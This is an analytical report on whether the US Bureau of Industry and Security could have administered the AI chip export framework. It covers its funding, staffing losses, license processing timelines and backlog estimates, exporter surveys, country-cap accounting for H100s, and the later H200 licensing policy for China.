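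For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, a law firm's summary of the request, lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers. The engineers are Export Administration's share of the new positions and would cost $11.7 million. Kessler told the committee that they would support enforcement, much like the 19 requested a year earlier. Export Administration would also get $20 million more for Section 232. The bureau did not describe any of the new positions in either year as being for officers who process license applications.

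Torres (2026), a trade lawyer, puts the total enforcement budget for 2027 at about $255 million, while Kessler's testimony gives $301 million. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of the new agents and 23 support specialists alone at nearly $152 million. Together with the $122 million that enforcement already had, that comes to about $274 million, which exceeds Torres's total, so Kessler's figure is more plausible.

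Roll Call also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. This argument helps explain the imbalance, since licensing officers bring in no fines by approving applications promptly or refusing them on good grounds.

Congress has been receptive so far. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* summary shows the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, released in November, provides $414.2 million.

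None of that money had reached the bureau by early December 2026. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), by the law firm Akin, explains that a stopgap law was keeping agencies largely at 2026 funding levels until December 11, and that the Senate had passed none of the year's twelve spending bills. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thought another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House budget office was preparing for one lasting until March 31, halfway through the fiscal year, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

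### Staff who left

The number of funded positions grew while experienced people were leaving. In a letter of July 29, 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Department of Commerce had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, citing a GAO report from June. Warren used the figure to help explain delays at the Bureau of Industry and Security, but it covers the whole department, including the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service, and is easy to confuse with a similar figure for the bureau's own losses.

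A separate figure of nearly 20 percent describes turnover at the bureau itself. The bureau may have shrunk by less than that, because it may have replaced some of the people who left. Warren evidently had no official count, because she asked in her letter how many employees had left the bureau since January 20, 2025, and how many of their positions it had refilled or eliminated.

If Export Administration lost people at that rate, about 40 of its roughly 200 employees would have left, more than twice the 19 positions requested for 2026. Even if the bureau had filled every vacancy, it would have replaced experienced officers with beginners. Licensing depends on knowledge that is hard to write down, such as which distributors have caused trouble before.

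Warren also suggested that applications were delayed because Kessler was holding them to review the documents himself. If so, more licensing officers would not have helped much, since he would still have reviewed their files.

### Time to hire and train

GAO's audit doesn't include how long the bureau takes to hire or train a licensing officer. The supply-chain office provides indirect evidence. It received 104 positions in fiscal 2023, and about one in six was still empty at the end of fiscal 2024, at least a year later. It was a new office hiring for unusual skills, so an established one might do better. The bureau was able to hire with the Ukraine money when Congress relaxed the rules, but those jobs were temporary.

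The bureau's budget assumptions were optimistic. For fiscal year 2026 it requested 226 new enforcement positions and expected them to provide 176 years of full-time work, an average of a little over nine months per recruit. According to Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), the funding became law on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, so even an agent who started that day could have worked only about eight months of it.

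Training is harder to measure. The bureau describes the engineers and analysts who evaluate applications as "highly trained". GAO reported in February 2025 that staffing gaps and limited training had hampered Commerce's monitoring of exported firearms. Chip applications are among the more technical ones, but neither the bureau nor GAO says how long a new officer needs before deciding cases alone.

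If Congress had approved 25 more licensing positions on the day the bureau published the framework, 120 days before exporters had to comply, and hiring had gone as it did at the supply-chain office, about four of the positions would still have been empty a year later. Many of the others would have been filled only after the first large data center applications had arrived.

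## Processing a license application

The first large data center applications would have gone to existing licensing officers, under a timetable dating from 1995. Suppose the Mexican cloud provider from the earlier example had ordered its 5,000 H100s and its supplier had applied for a license in May 2025.

### From registration to the President

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the export regulations, sets out the procedure. The processing period starts when the bureau registers the application by entering it into its electronic system.

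Within nine days, a licensing officer has to check how the supplier classified the chips, ask for any missing documents, and either decide the application or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The departments can waive their review of some types of application in advance, but they are very unlikely to have done so for 5,000 H100s. Each department has 10 days to point out missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and a legal basis. If it sends nothing, the bureau assumes it has no objection.

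The bureau can decide by about day 39 if the departments agree. Otherwise, the case goes up through a series of committees, each with its own deadline.

| Step | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau reviews and refers the application | 9 | 9 |
| Departments send their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting department appeals | 5 | 58 |
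| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting department appeals | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, which is also the deadline for the bureau to resolve the application or refer it to the President.

All four departments sit on the Operating Committee, but its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, decides alone. The two higher bodies decide by majority vote. A Senate-confirmed official has to request an appeal to the first, and the head of the department has to request an appeal to the second. Few cabinet secretaries would take up a dispute over one cloud provider's servers, so the Commerce chair's decision would probably have been final in most cases.

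Validated end-user applications follow a different process, in which any department can block approval. The regulations also call for a decision within 30 days, a third of the time allowed for an ordinary license. That time limit dates from 2007 or earlier, long before the framework added its 19 conditions for data centers.

### Days that do not count

The 90 days do not include time the applicant spends answering questions or considering proposed conditions. They can also exclude time US officials spend checking the buyer before the bureau issues a license, and time the State Department spends seeking assurances from the buyer's government, if officials send those requests promptly.

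Much of the work on the framework's hardest cases would have happened during these pauses. If the Mexican provider had wanted chips beyond its country's cap, the application would have depended on security assurances from the Mexican government, and the talks could have lasted months without counting toward the 90-day limit. A written question from an officer about the provider's customers would also have stopped the clock. The bureau could therefore have met the limit while the provider waited most of a year for its chips.

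The bureau calls the limit "statutory", which overstates its legal force. The limit comes from an executive order published in the Federal Register (1995) and from the regulations that carry it out. In the U.S. Code, Congress says only that licensing "should be consistent" with that order. It says this in a "sense of Congress", a provision that expresses Congress's opinion without imposing a duty. In another such provision, Congress asks the bureau to make its best efforts to generally decide applications within 30 days.

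The regulation gives the applicant no remedy when the Bureau of Industry and Security is late. A department that misses its 30-day deadline loses its chance to object, but an exporter whose application reaches day 91 does not receive a license by default. Deadlines within the process are also less firm than they look. The regulation sets a fixed 14 days for a decision by the bureau's *Operating Committee (OC)*, but on its web page about the committee, the bureau promises a decision within 14 days "on average".

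The law also bars the bureau from charging application fees, so a surge in applications brings in no money to pay for more officers.

### Conditions that disappeared

A department with concerns about an export may still accept it if the license contains the right conditions. For the Mexican provider, such conditions might have restricted who could rent the chips. GAO found that the bureau had sometimes removed conditions without consulting the departments that proposed them. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which, they said, the bureau had removed conditions already agreed in the Operating Committee. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. The officials discovered the removals only when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new applications.

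The bureau acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven and said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. It said that in three of the five, the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in two they concerned items or uses that were not part of the sale. The bureau relied on a 2014 memorandum in which it had told the departments how to avoid redundant conditions. Defense officials considered the memorandum outdated and confusing, and said both agencies agreed that it did not allow the bureau to act alone.

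Seven licenses are a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands the bureau issues, and if the bureau's account is right, most of the missing conditions would have changed little. But Defense came across these cases while looking for something else, so there may be others. The practice would also have mattered more under the framework, because with a presumption of approval and a Commerce chair deciding most disputes, Defense would have had to rely on conditions to limit the risk of sales it could not stop.

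In 2023 the bureau agreed to send such disagreements to the committees instead of removing conditions itself. That would not have helped in the seven cases, because the committee had already ruled on them. The bureau also says that escalation lengthens processing times.

The departments also use the committees to get information. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial only because a formal dispute gives all the departments more documents. The bureau works on applications in an unclassified system, then sends them to the departments through a classified one that Defense runs. No single system holds everything a reviewer needs. The bureau requested $3.5 million to start modernizing its systems in fiscal 2025, but its budget stayed flat that year.

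### The official figures

In the official series, the counts for 2013 and 2023 cover fiscal years and the later figures cover calendar years, so the last three months of 2023 are missing.

| Period | Applications processed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | 24,782 | not in the series |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 |
| Calendar 2024 | not in the series | 60 |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 |

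The two most recent averages come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The bureau calls its processing expeditious there because 62 days is well below 90.

The 90-day limit is a generous standard because it leaves time for a dispute to reach the President. An application that nobody disputes should be finished by about day 39, and one that the Operating Committee settles should be finished by day 53. In 2025 the average application took more than 53 days.

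The 2023 total was normal for the period. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) counted 189,814 applications in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, an average of nearly 38,000 a year. The 2025 total therefore fell below the level the bureau had sustained for about six years.

### How much more work the queue could take

Little's law gives an estimate of how many applications were open at a time. In a stable queue, the average number of open cases equals the average number completed per day multiplied by the average number of days each one takes.

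In fiscal 2023 the bureau completed 37,943 applications, or 104 a day. Each took an average of 38 days, so about 3,950 were open at any time. In 2025 it completed about 84 a day, a fifth fewer, and each took an average of 62 days. That put the number open at about 5,200, nearly a third more than in fiscal 2023.

The same method can be used to estimate how much the framework's applications would have lengthened the queue. The estimate assumes that other applications arrive at the rate the bureau completed them in 2025, that staff cannot work faster, and that officers take applications in order. Every extra application would then add to the backlog, and a new applicant would wait for the bureau to clear that backlog at 84 applications a day. The table uses the low and high cases from the worked estimate of filings, and a middle case in which resellers could use the small-order exception.

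| Extra applications per year | Open workload after one year, in ordinary cases | Wait after one year | Wait after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 62 days | 62 days |
| 320 | 5,500 | 66 days | 70 days |
| 1,910 | 7,100 | 85 days | 108 days |
| 4,310 | 9,500 | 114 days | 165 days |
| 4,310, each as much work as two ordinary cases | 13,800 | 165 days | 268 days |

In the low case, exporters would barely have noticed a change. About 2,300 extra applications a year, an 8 percent increase, would have been enough to push the wait to 90 days within twelve months. In the high case, the wait would have reached 90 days in about six and a half months.

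Those figures spread the applications evenly over the year, but the framework's compliance date would probably have caused a rush of applications. Every 1,000 that arrive at once add about 12 days to the wait of everyone behind them, including exporters of goods unrelated to AI.

This is a crude model. An application spends part of the 62 days with other departments, and officers with spare time would absorb some of the extra work before the backlog grew. Managers could also have moved chip applications to the front of the queue, which would have shifted the delay onto other exporters.

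The model also uses the 2025 pace as the staff's limit. In fiscal 2023 the bureau completed about 7,400 more applications than in 2025, well above the 4,310 in the high case. At that earlier pace, it could have handled the framework's license applications, at least by number. Whether the framework was workable therefore depends heavily on why the bureau slowed down.

### Applications the average leaves out

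The official averages cover only applications the bureau has finished processing. Suppose it receives 100 applications, decides 90 of them in 40 days each, and sets the other 10 aside. Its average for that year is 40 days, however long the 10 have waited. If it decides them a year later, its average goes up even though it has cleared the backlog.

The estimate of 5,200 open cases has the same flaw, because it uses the same average. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article in Transport Topics, gives figures for another estimate. Two people familiar with the data said that processed licenses fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025, and a person familiar with the bureau's operations said that applications fell by 15 percent. If the number processed fell 25 percent to 30,500, the bureau processed about 40,700 in 2024. If it also received 40,700 applications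 in 2024, it would have received about 34,600 in 2025 and ended that year with about 4,100 more open applications than it started with.

That result is fragile because it is a small difference between two large numbers from anonymous sources, but it fits other reporting. In MarineLink's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters story, sources said thousands of applications were stalled, and a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) later cited that story for the claim that processing times were at a 30-year high. The official was describing the backlog, though, and no published series of processing times supports that claim.

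Returned applications also make the average processing time look shorter. In fiscal 2023 the bureau approved 85 percent of applications and denied 2 percent. Most of the other 13 percent, nearly 5,000 applications, were presumably returned without action, often because something was missing. If the exporter reapplies, the regulation treats it as a new application and restarts the clock, so the wait for a single sale can be counted as two shorter ones.

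Britain publishes the share of license applications completed within a set time, which is more useful than an average because it shows how many applicants waited longer. According to the *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*, the government's licensing unit completed 60 percent of 15,464 standard applications within 20 working days, against a target of 70 percent.

### What exporters report

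Exporters describe much longer waits than the bureau does. According to Transport Topics, the Semiconductor Industry Association collected data from members including Intel and AMD, which waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The article does not give the number of applications. The person familiar with the bureau's operations said that chips for allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the average covers unusually sensitive sales.

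CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* draws on 31 substantive responses to a survey of exporters conducted between January and March 2026. Fifty-six percent reported an average review time of more than 180 days, 33 percent more than 300 days, and only 22 percent an average within the 90-day limit. These percentages match 15, 9 and 6 firms out of 27. The median was 210 days for the 20 firms that listed China as a primary market and 135 days for the 7 that did not.

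The researchers sent the survey through three industry associations, which have an interest in faster licensing, and they acknowledge that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. About two-thirds of the firms were in the semiconductor industry, and 94 percent had more than 500 employees. The figures therefore don't represent the average exporter well, but these are the kinds of firms that would have filed applications under the framework.

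Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports on a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council. The survey drew 31 respondents, but only about 20 answered some of the questions. Two-thirds had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had licenses pending for one to two years. More than half said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months. The council represents companies that trade with China, and it opposes many of the current controls. A company with 50 prompt approvals and one stuck application would count among the two-thirds, so that figure doesn't measure average processing time.

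The surveys and the official average of 62 days can both be right. China accounted for about 13 percent of applications in fiscal 2018 to 2022, according to the Inspector General. If that share still held and those applications took 210 days on average, the rest would need to average about 40 days to produce the official figure. This calculation shows only that the figures are compatible. It is not an estimate, because the 210-day figure comes from just 20 firms.

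The industry figures most relevant to the framework are the 76 days for chips to allies and the 135 days for firms outside the China trade. Neither sample is large or random enough to give a reliable average for a country such as Mexico, but both suggest that chip applications for friendly destinations took longer than 62 days, even though these should be among the easier to approve.

### What caused the delays

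The average processing time had already reached 60 days in calendar 2024, before the change of administration. The bureau has not explained the rise from 38 days. Its annual report for 2024 might have explained it but was still missing in July 2026, when Senator Warren asked for it in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

A change in method may explain some of the increase. The previous leadership published the 38-day figure, and the current leadership published the 60-day figure, which makes its own 62 days look normal. The bureau does not say whether both averages treat stopped days the same way. If they do, the bureau was already slowing before it lost staff in 2025, and the framework would have come at a bad time whoever ran the bureau.

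The official averages also suggest that 2025 was barely worse than 2024, but they leave out whatever was still pending.

The bureau defends its figures by citing the 43-day government shutdown in the last quarter of 2025. If all licensing had stopped, each application finished in the seven weeks between the shutdown and the end of the year would have taken about 43 days longer, raising the annual average by about six days. Most of the effect would appear in the 2026 figures. The shutdown also came too late to explain the backlog that Reuters reported in August.

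The evidence for policy pauses is strong. Around February 5, 2025, the bureau began pausing many reviews, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review*. The Semiconductor Industry Association heard that there was no formal hold, but that the acting under secretary wanted to check that licenses matched the new administration's policy. Kevin Wolf, a former senior bureau official, knew of no earlier freeze on that scale. Bloomberg reporters later examined photos of a licensing officer's operating procedures and found that the pause was in effect in March. Exporters would have filed the first applications under the framework only two months later.

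CSIS's respondents described a later version of the same problem, in which applications for China sat at the final approval stage while staff waited for guidance from the bureau's leaders. Kate Koren, who left the bureau in January 2026 and co-wrote the CSIS study, blames unclear policy after President Trump met President Xi in October 2025, and heavy turnover, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). Her account may explain why the delays continued, but the backlog was already large about three months before that meeting.

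One current and two former employees told NPR that Under Secretary Kessler personally screens all applications because he fears a wrong decision. Bloomberg's sources said instead that he insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and has a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely weighed in on individual cases.

He can't be reading every application closely, because the bureau finished about 120 per working day in 2025, and five minutes on each would take ten hours. He more likely clears most of them quickly and holds back a few, which would fit with a moderate official average and some very long waits. He did not cause the first pause, which began before he took office in March 2025. The person familiar with the bureau's operations said the administration's tighter control had not caused a backlog.

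**Stricter reviews.** Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that before this administration, licenses were "being rubber-stamped, even for sensitive technologies". The bureau says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, and that the bureau granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

Older data only partly support Kessler's charge of rubber-stamping. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported bureau figures on 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the list between 2018 and 2023, a period that includes much of Trump's first term. The bureau approved 2,641 of them, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth $545 billion. It stopped most of the trade by value, which is hard to call rubber-stamping. The 2 percent denial rate across all applications in 2023 is better evidence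 for Kessler, although companies may not apply for licenses they expect the bureau to refuse.

His defense also does not explain why applications would go undecided. Denials take longer than approvals because the applicant has 20 days to respond to a notice of intent to deny, and the denial can take until the 45th day to become final. That accounts for weeks of delay, but some exporters have waited more than a year.

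Some of the fall in output was harmless because the bureau received fewer applications. It had relaxed its requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom, and applications for the two countries fell by about 50 percent in the first three months of 2025, according to an official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). If applications for close allies are usually quick to process, having fewer of them would also raise the average processing time, even if nobody worked more slowly.

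The bureau lost 101 people, 19 percent of its staff, after 2024, according to personnel data cited by Bloomberg. The losses included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Output fell by about the same proportion, but that may be a coincidence, because demand also fell.

The stage at which an application waits helps to separate these causes. A shortage of officers would leave applications waiting at the start, before an officer picked them up, while holds by the bureau's leaders would leave them waiting after the officer had finished. CSIS's respondents reported both long periods before an officer took the case and China applications stuck at the final stage. The leadership's holds therefore probably caused the longest waits, with staff losses slowing the ordinary cases. If so, a framework that mostly covered friendly countries would have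 suffered more from the shortage of officers than the China trade did, unless the leadership had held the framework's applications too.

Congress may eventually get the numbers needed to check this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa, would require the bureau to report every quarter how many applications are at each stage, from receipt to final validation, the median times, and how many have been pending for 90 days or more. Another bill on licensing delays passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in June 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026), and two senators have introduced it.

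## Counting chips against country and company limits

A licensing officer can decide most applications without knowing about any others. Under a country cap, the officer would also have needed to know how many chips the bureau had already approved for that country and what had happened to those chips.

The bureau would therefore have needed a single up-to-date ledger, with an account for each capped country and each validated company. Its staff would have had to add a sale's TPP when they granted a license, record when the chips shipped, move them to another account if the owner reexported them, and subtract them if they went back to the manufacturer or stopped working.

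### The limits in chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security capped each country in the middle group at 790 million TPP, or about 49,400 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. The White House rounded this to 50,000 advanced chips. The cap could have doubled with security assurances.

The cap limited total installed chips and did not reset each year. If Mexico had reached it in 2025, Mexican buyers could have received no more chips under ordinary licenses until 2028, unless some of the existing ones left the country or failed. The cap excluded chips exported before 2025, small orders, chips that factories and warehouses held under the manufacturing exception, and chips for validated end users.

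A national validated end user (NVEU) had its own limit, which rose over time:

| Quarter | Limit per company in each country (million TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 39,600 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 59,300 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 79,100 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 98,900 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 118,700 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 168,100 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 217,600 |
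| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 267,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 316,500 |

From the second quarter of 2026, an NVEU's limit grew by 791 million TPP each quarter. One NVEU could have added slightly more computing power in three months than all of a country's ordinary licensees could install in three years. AGORA's copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a company to get a separate authorization for each country, so the ledger would have needed a separate account for each company in each country.

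The limits changed quarterly, but companies reported only every six months. An operator with 130,000 H100s in March 2026 would have been 11,300 over the limit. By the end of June the limit would have risen to 168,100, so the same inventory would have been under it in the midyear report. An analyst could have found the March excess only by working out the earlier total from the dates the chips were received, which operators also had to report.

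The limits on universal validated end users (UVEUs) were percentages of a company's chips worldwide. A US cloud company with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in India, reaching the 7 percent limit. If it then scrapped 100,000 old chips in Texas, the Indian share would have risen to 7.8 percent without any new exports. The bureau did not make clear whether that would have been a violation.

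### What the bureau meant to count

The Bureau of Industry and Security described the country total in several ways. In the regulation, it said it would add up the total processing performance it had licensed to each destination since the start of 2025. In its explanation of the rule, it wrote that exports and reexports would count from January 13, 2025, the rule's effective date, and that chips would stop counting after loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. It told the press that applications would have a presumption of approval until the chips "exported or reexported" to a country exceeded its allocation. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave a starting date of January 1.

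Courts generally give a regulation's text priority over the agency's explanation of it, so licenses would probably have been the official measure. But until the compliance date of May 15, 2025, a Mexican company with no Chinese parent could still buy H100s without a license, and those chips would not have counted toward a total of licensed TPP. Buyers who knew a cap was coming had good reason to order early.

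### One year of Mexico's cap

Suppose the bureau had licensed 30,000 H100s for Mexico by the end of 2025, and all of them had arrived. They would have used 480 million TPP of the country's limit and left 310 million. Early in 2026, a bank applies for 10,000 H100s (160 million TPP), a cloud provider for 5,000 (80 million) and a telecom company for 8,000 (128 million). The applications total 368 million TPP, which is 58 million more than remains, so the bureau can't approve all three in full.

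The bank applies first, but the Department of Defense objects and the case goes to the Operating Committee. Meanwhile, the bureau approves the other two applications. The rule set no order of priority, so applying first gives the bank no claim to the space under the limit.

The table follows the year in millions of TPP, using each of the bureau's descriptions of the total.

| Event in 2026 | Licensed | Shipped | Installed |
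|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Cloud provider gets its license | 560 | 480 | 480 |
| Telecom company gets its license | 688 | 480 | 480 |
| Cloud provider's chips arrive | 688 | 560 | 560 |
| Cloud provider sells 1,000 H100s to a Brazilian company | 688 | 560 | 544 |
| Cloud provider scraps 200 H100s | 688 | 560 | 541 |
| **Room left under the cap in December** | **102** | **230** | **249** |

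In December the committee clears the bank's application. If the bureau counts licenses, it has to refuse the full order, because 160 million TPP exceeds the 102 million left under the cap. If it counts shipments or installed chips, it can approve the order. But the telecom company still has a valid, unused license. If its chips also arrive, Mexico will have 829 million TPP installed, 39 million over the cap.

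To count correctly, the bureau has to add the installed chips to the licenses still outstanding. The total is 669 million TPP, which leaves room for about 7,600 of the bank's 10,000 chips.

If the telecom company runs out of money and its license expires unused in the spring of 2027, the 128 million TPP should come off Mexico's account. But the regulation counted licenses cumulatively and had no rule for subtracting unused ones. By that count, Mexico would have only 102 million TPP left, when the true figure would be 249 million. Mexican companies would be unable to buy the difference, equal to 9,200 H100s. The bureau could have corrected most of this error itself, since it knows when its licenses expire.

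The sale to Brazil could leave the 1,000 H100s running in a Brazilian data center without counting toward either Mexico's or Brazil's total. The chips amount to 16 million TPP, which is below the yearly limit for small orders, so the cloud provider could probably have reexported them under that exception. Mexico's total should then fall by 16 million TPP, but Brazil's should not rise, because small orders do not count against caps.

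If the provider had sold the servers to another Mexican company instead, it would have needed a license for a transfer inside Mexico. Adding up all the TPP licensed to Mexico would then count the same chips twice.

Chips for an Indian company's data center in Osaka would have needed a license. Japan had no cap, but the bureau's cap policy also covered companies headquartered in capped countries. The bureau did not specify whether these chips would have counted against India's cap or against no cap.

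### Where the numbers would have come from

Licensed TPP is the easiest entry to obtain. Exporters would have reported it in one box of the application form in SNAP-R, the bureau's online portal. The bureau encouraged but did not require them to show their calculation. An officer could check the total by multiplying the number of chips by their rating.

Shipments are harder to track. Exporters file a record in the Automated Export System when goods leave the United States. But Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and much server assembly also happens abroad. A server sent straight from Taiwan to Brazil needs no export filing in the United States, even if it needs a US license. The bureau would have had to get shipment records from the seller, perhaps by requiring them as a condition of the license.

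When chips were reexported, the bureau would have received a new license application or, for small orders, an email. Neither would automatically have led anyone to subtract those chips from the first country's total.

Retired chips are the least reliable entry in the count, because only validated end users had to report them regularly. Other owners had little reason to report them, since the freed room under the limit would have gone to the whole country and a competitor might have taken it. But smugglers would have had a strong reason to report chips as lost or broken, because the bureau would have made room for replacements if it had subtracted those chips without checking.

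### SNAP-R, CUESS and USXPORTS

The bureau processes applications in CUESS (the Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System) and refers them to other departments through USXPORTS, Defense's classified system. The bureau keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified SharePoint site and sends supporting material for disputed cases by classified email.

GAO found that these systems connect poorly. Defense officials said USXPORTS was supposed to be the official licensing database for all the agencies. The bureau uses it only for referrals and keeps CUESS as its main system. Other departments have had access to CUESS only during certain periods, such as the pandemic and long USXPORTS outages. Energy officials complained that searching several systems for documents takes a lot of time.

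The bureau told GAO that it would help to let documents pass from CUESS into USXPORTS and to have a single portal for classified information that every reviewer could open. It also pointed out that any new information-sharing functions in USXPORTS would be up to Defense, so the bureau could not have fixed everything with its own money.

For a cap, this split would have mattered most during interagency review. The final decision on each application is in CUESS, so the ledger would naturally have belonged there. But a Defense reviewer deciding whether to object to the bank's order would have been working in USXPORTS and would have needed to get the current balance from outside that system.

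The bureau's public web page might have served as the running count. It had a "Country Allocation Dashboard", a downloadable PDF listing each country's cap and the TPP licensed to date, and the bureau promised to track progress regularly. The page was last updated on January 15, 2025, the day the bureau published the rule, but this isn't evidence of neglect, because Commerce dropped the framework before exporters had to comply. To be useful as a count, the PDF would have to be replaced after every approval. Otherwise, two officers could have allocated the same remaining space under a cap.

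Keeping a running total of licenses would not have required elaborate software. The worked estimate of filings has between 240 and 1,160 licenses for large orders a year, which one careful analyst could track in a spreadsheet. Small sales through resellers would have added up to 2,400 more in the high case, which is still manageable. Tracking shipments and installed chips would have been harder because the bureau would have depended on foreign companies for the data. GAO examined how departments share information about applications but did not test whether the bureau could match licenses to export filings, so its findings are only indirect evidence on this point.

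### The H200 rule for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since adopted its own volume limit for China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which has about the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, to approved customers there. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X also qualifies.

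To get this treatment, an exporter has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity needed for US buyers;
- the chips are not for military or weapons uses;
- the Chinese buyer has procedures to keep prohibited users from renting the chips remotely, and has disclosed any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries;
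- the buyer's site has adequate physical security, which the exporter must describe;
- an independent US laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves.

The laboratory must have no ties to the seller or buyer and must do the testing in the United States. It can test a sample from each batch. This should stop a seller from shipping a faster chip under the H200's name, but it doesn't show where the chips go afterwards.

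Unlike the framework's caps, the volume limit depends on US sales. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that chip shipped to customers for use in the United States between its launch and the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that sales on this scale would still greatly improve China's capabilities.

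This limit is much easier to administer in several ways. Each chip has one destination account, and the manufacturer should know most of the figures on both sides of the calculation. The new policy also covers only exports from the United States, so every approved shipment should produce an export filing. The government also has an import record, because a 25 percent tariff now applies to these chips when they enter the country on their way to foreign customers. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), the tariff was a way to collect the share of H200 sales that Trump had announced.

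Two gaps remain. A manufacturer can count the chips it sold to a US cloud company, but it may not know how many the company later sent to its data centers abroad. Counting those chips would inflate US sales and therefore the Chinese allowance. The limit also refers to chips "exported" to China. If the bureau checked each application only against past exports, it could repeat the error in the Mexican example and approve several applications that together exceed the limit before any chips had shipped.

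The bureau expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year. It said it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications but did not say how. According to Mondaq, Congress set aside at least $10 million in the 2026 spending package to enforce the end-use and end-user restrictions on advanced chips.

### The records released in November 2026

License records are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some of them on November 19, 2026, the day the bureau removed the framework from the regulations. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used a power in the export control law that allows disclosure in the national interest.

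In records covering December 2025 to May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the bureau approved about 879,000, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a repost that deserves more caution, puts the number at 879,868 chips in 21 applications as of May 11. That is about 26 percent of the chips requested, although some of the other applications may still have been pending.

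At the H200's rating, the approved chips total about 14 billion TPP, nearly 18 times the three-year cap the framework would have set for Mexico or India. If all of them shipped, the 50 percent limit would require US sales of at least 1.76 million of the same chips. The press accounts of the records do not include the US sales figures needed to check whether the limit would be met.

Critics have focused on the buyers. About 31 percent of the approved chips were meant for four firms that the Pentagon lists as alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). Chris McGuire, a former White House national security official, questioned whether Commerce "conducted any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

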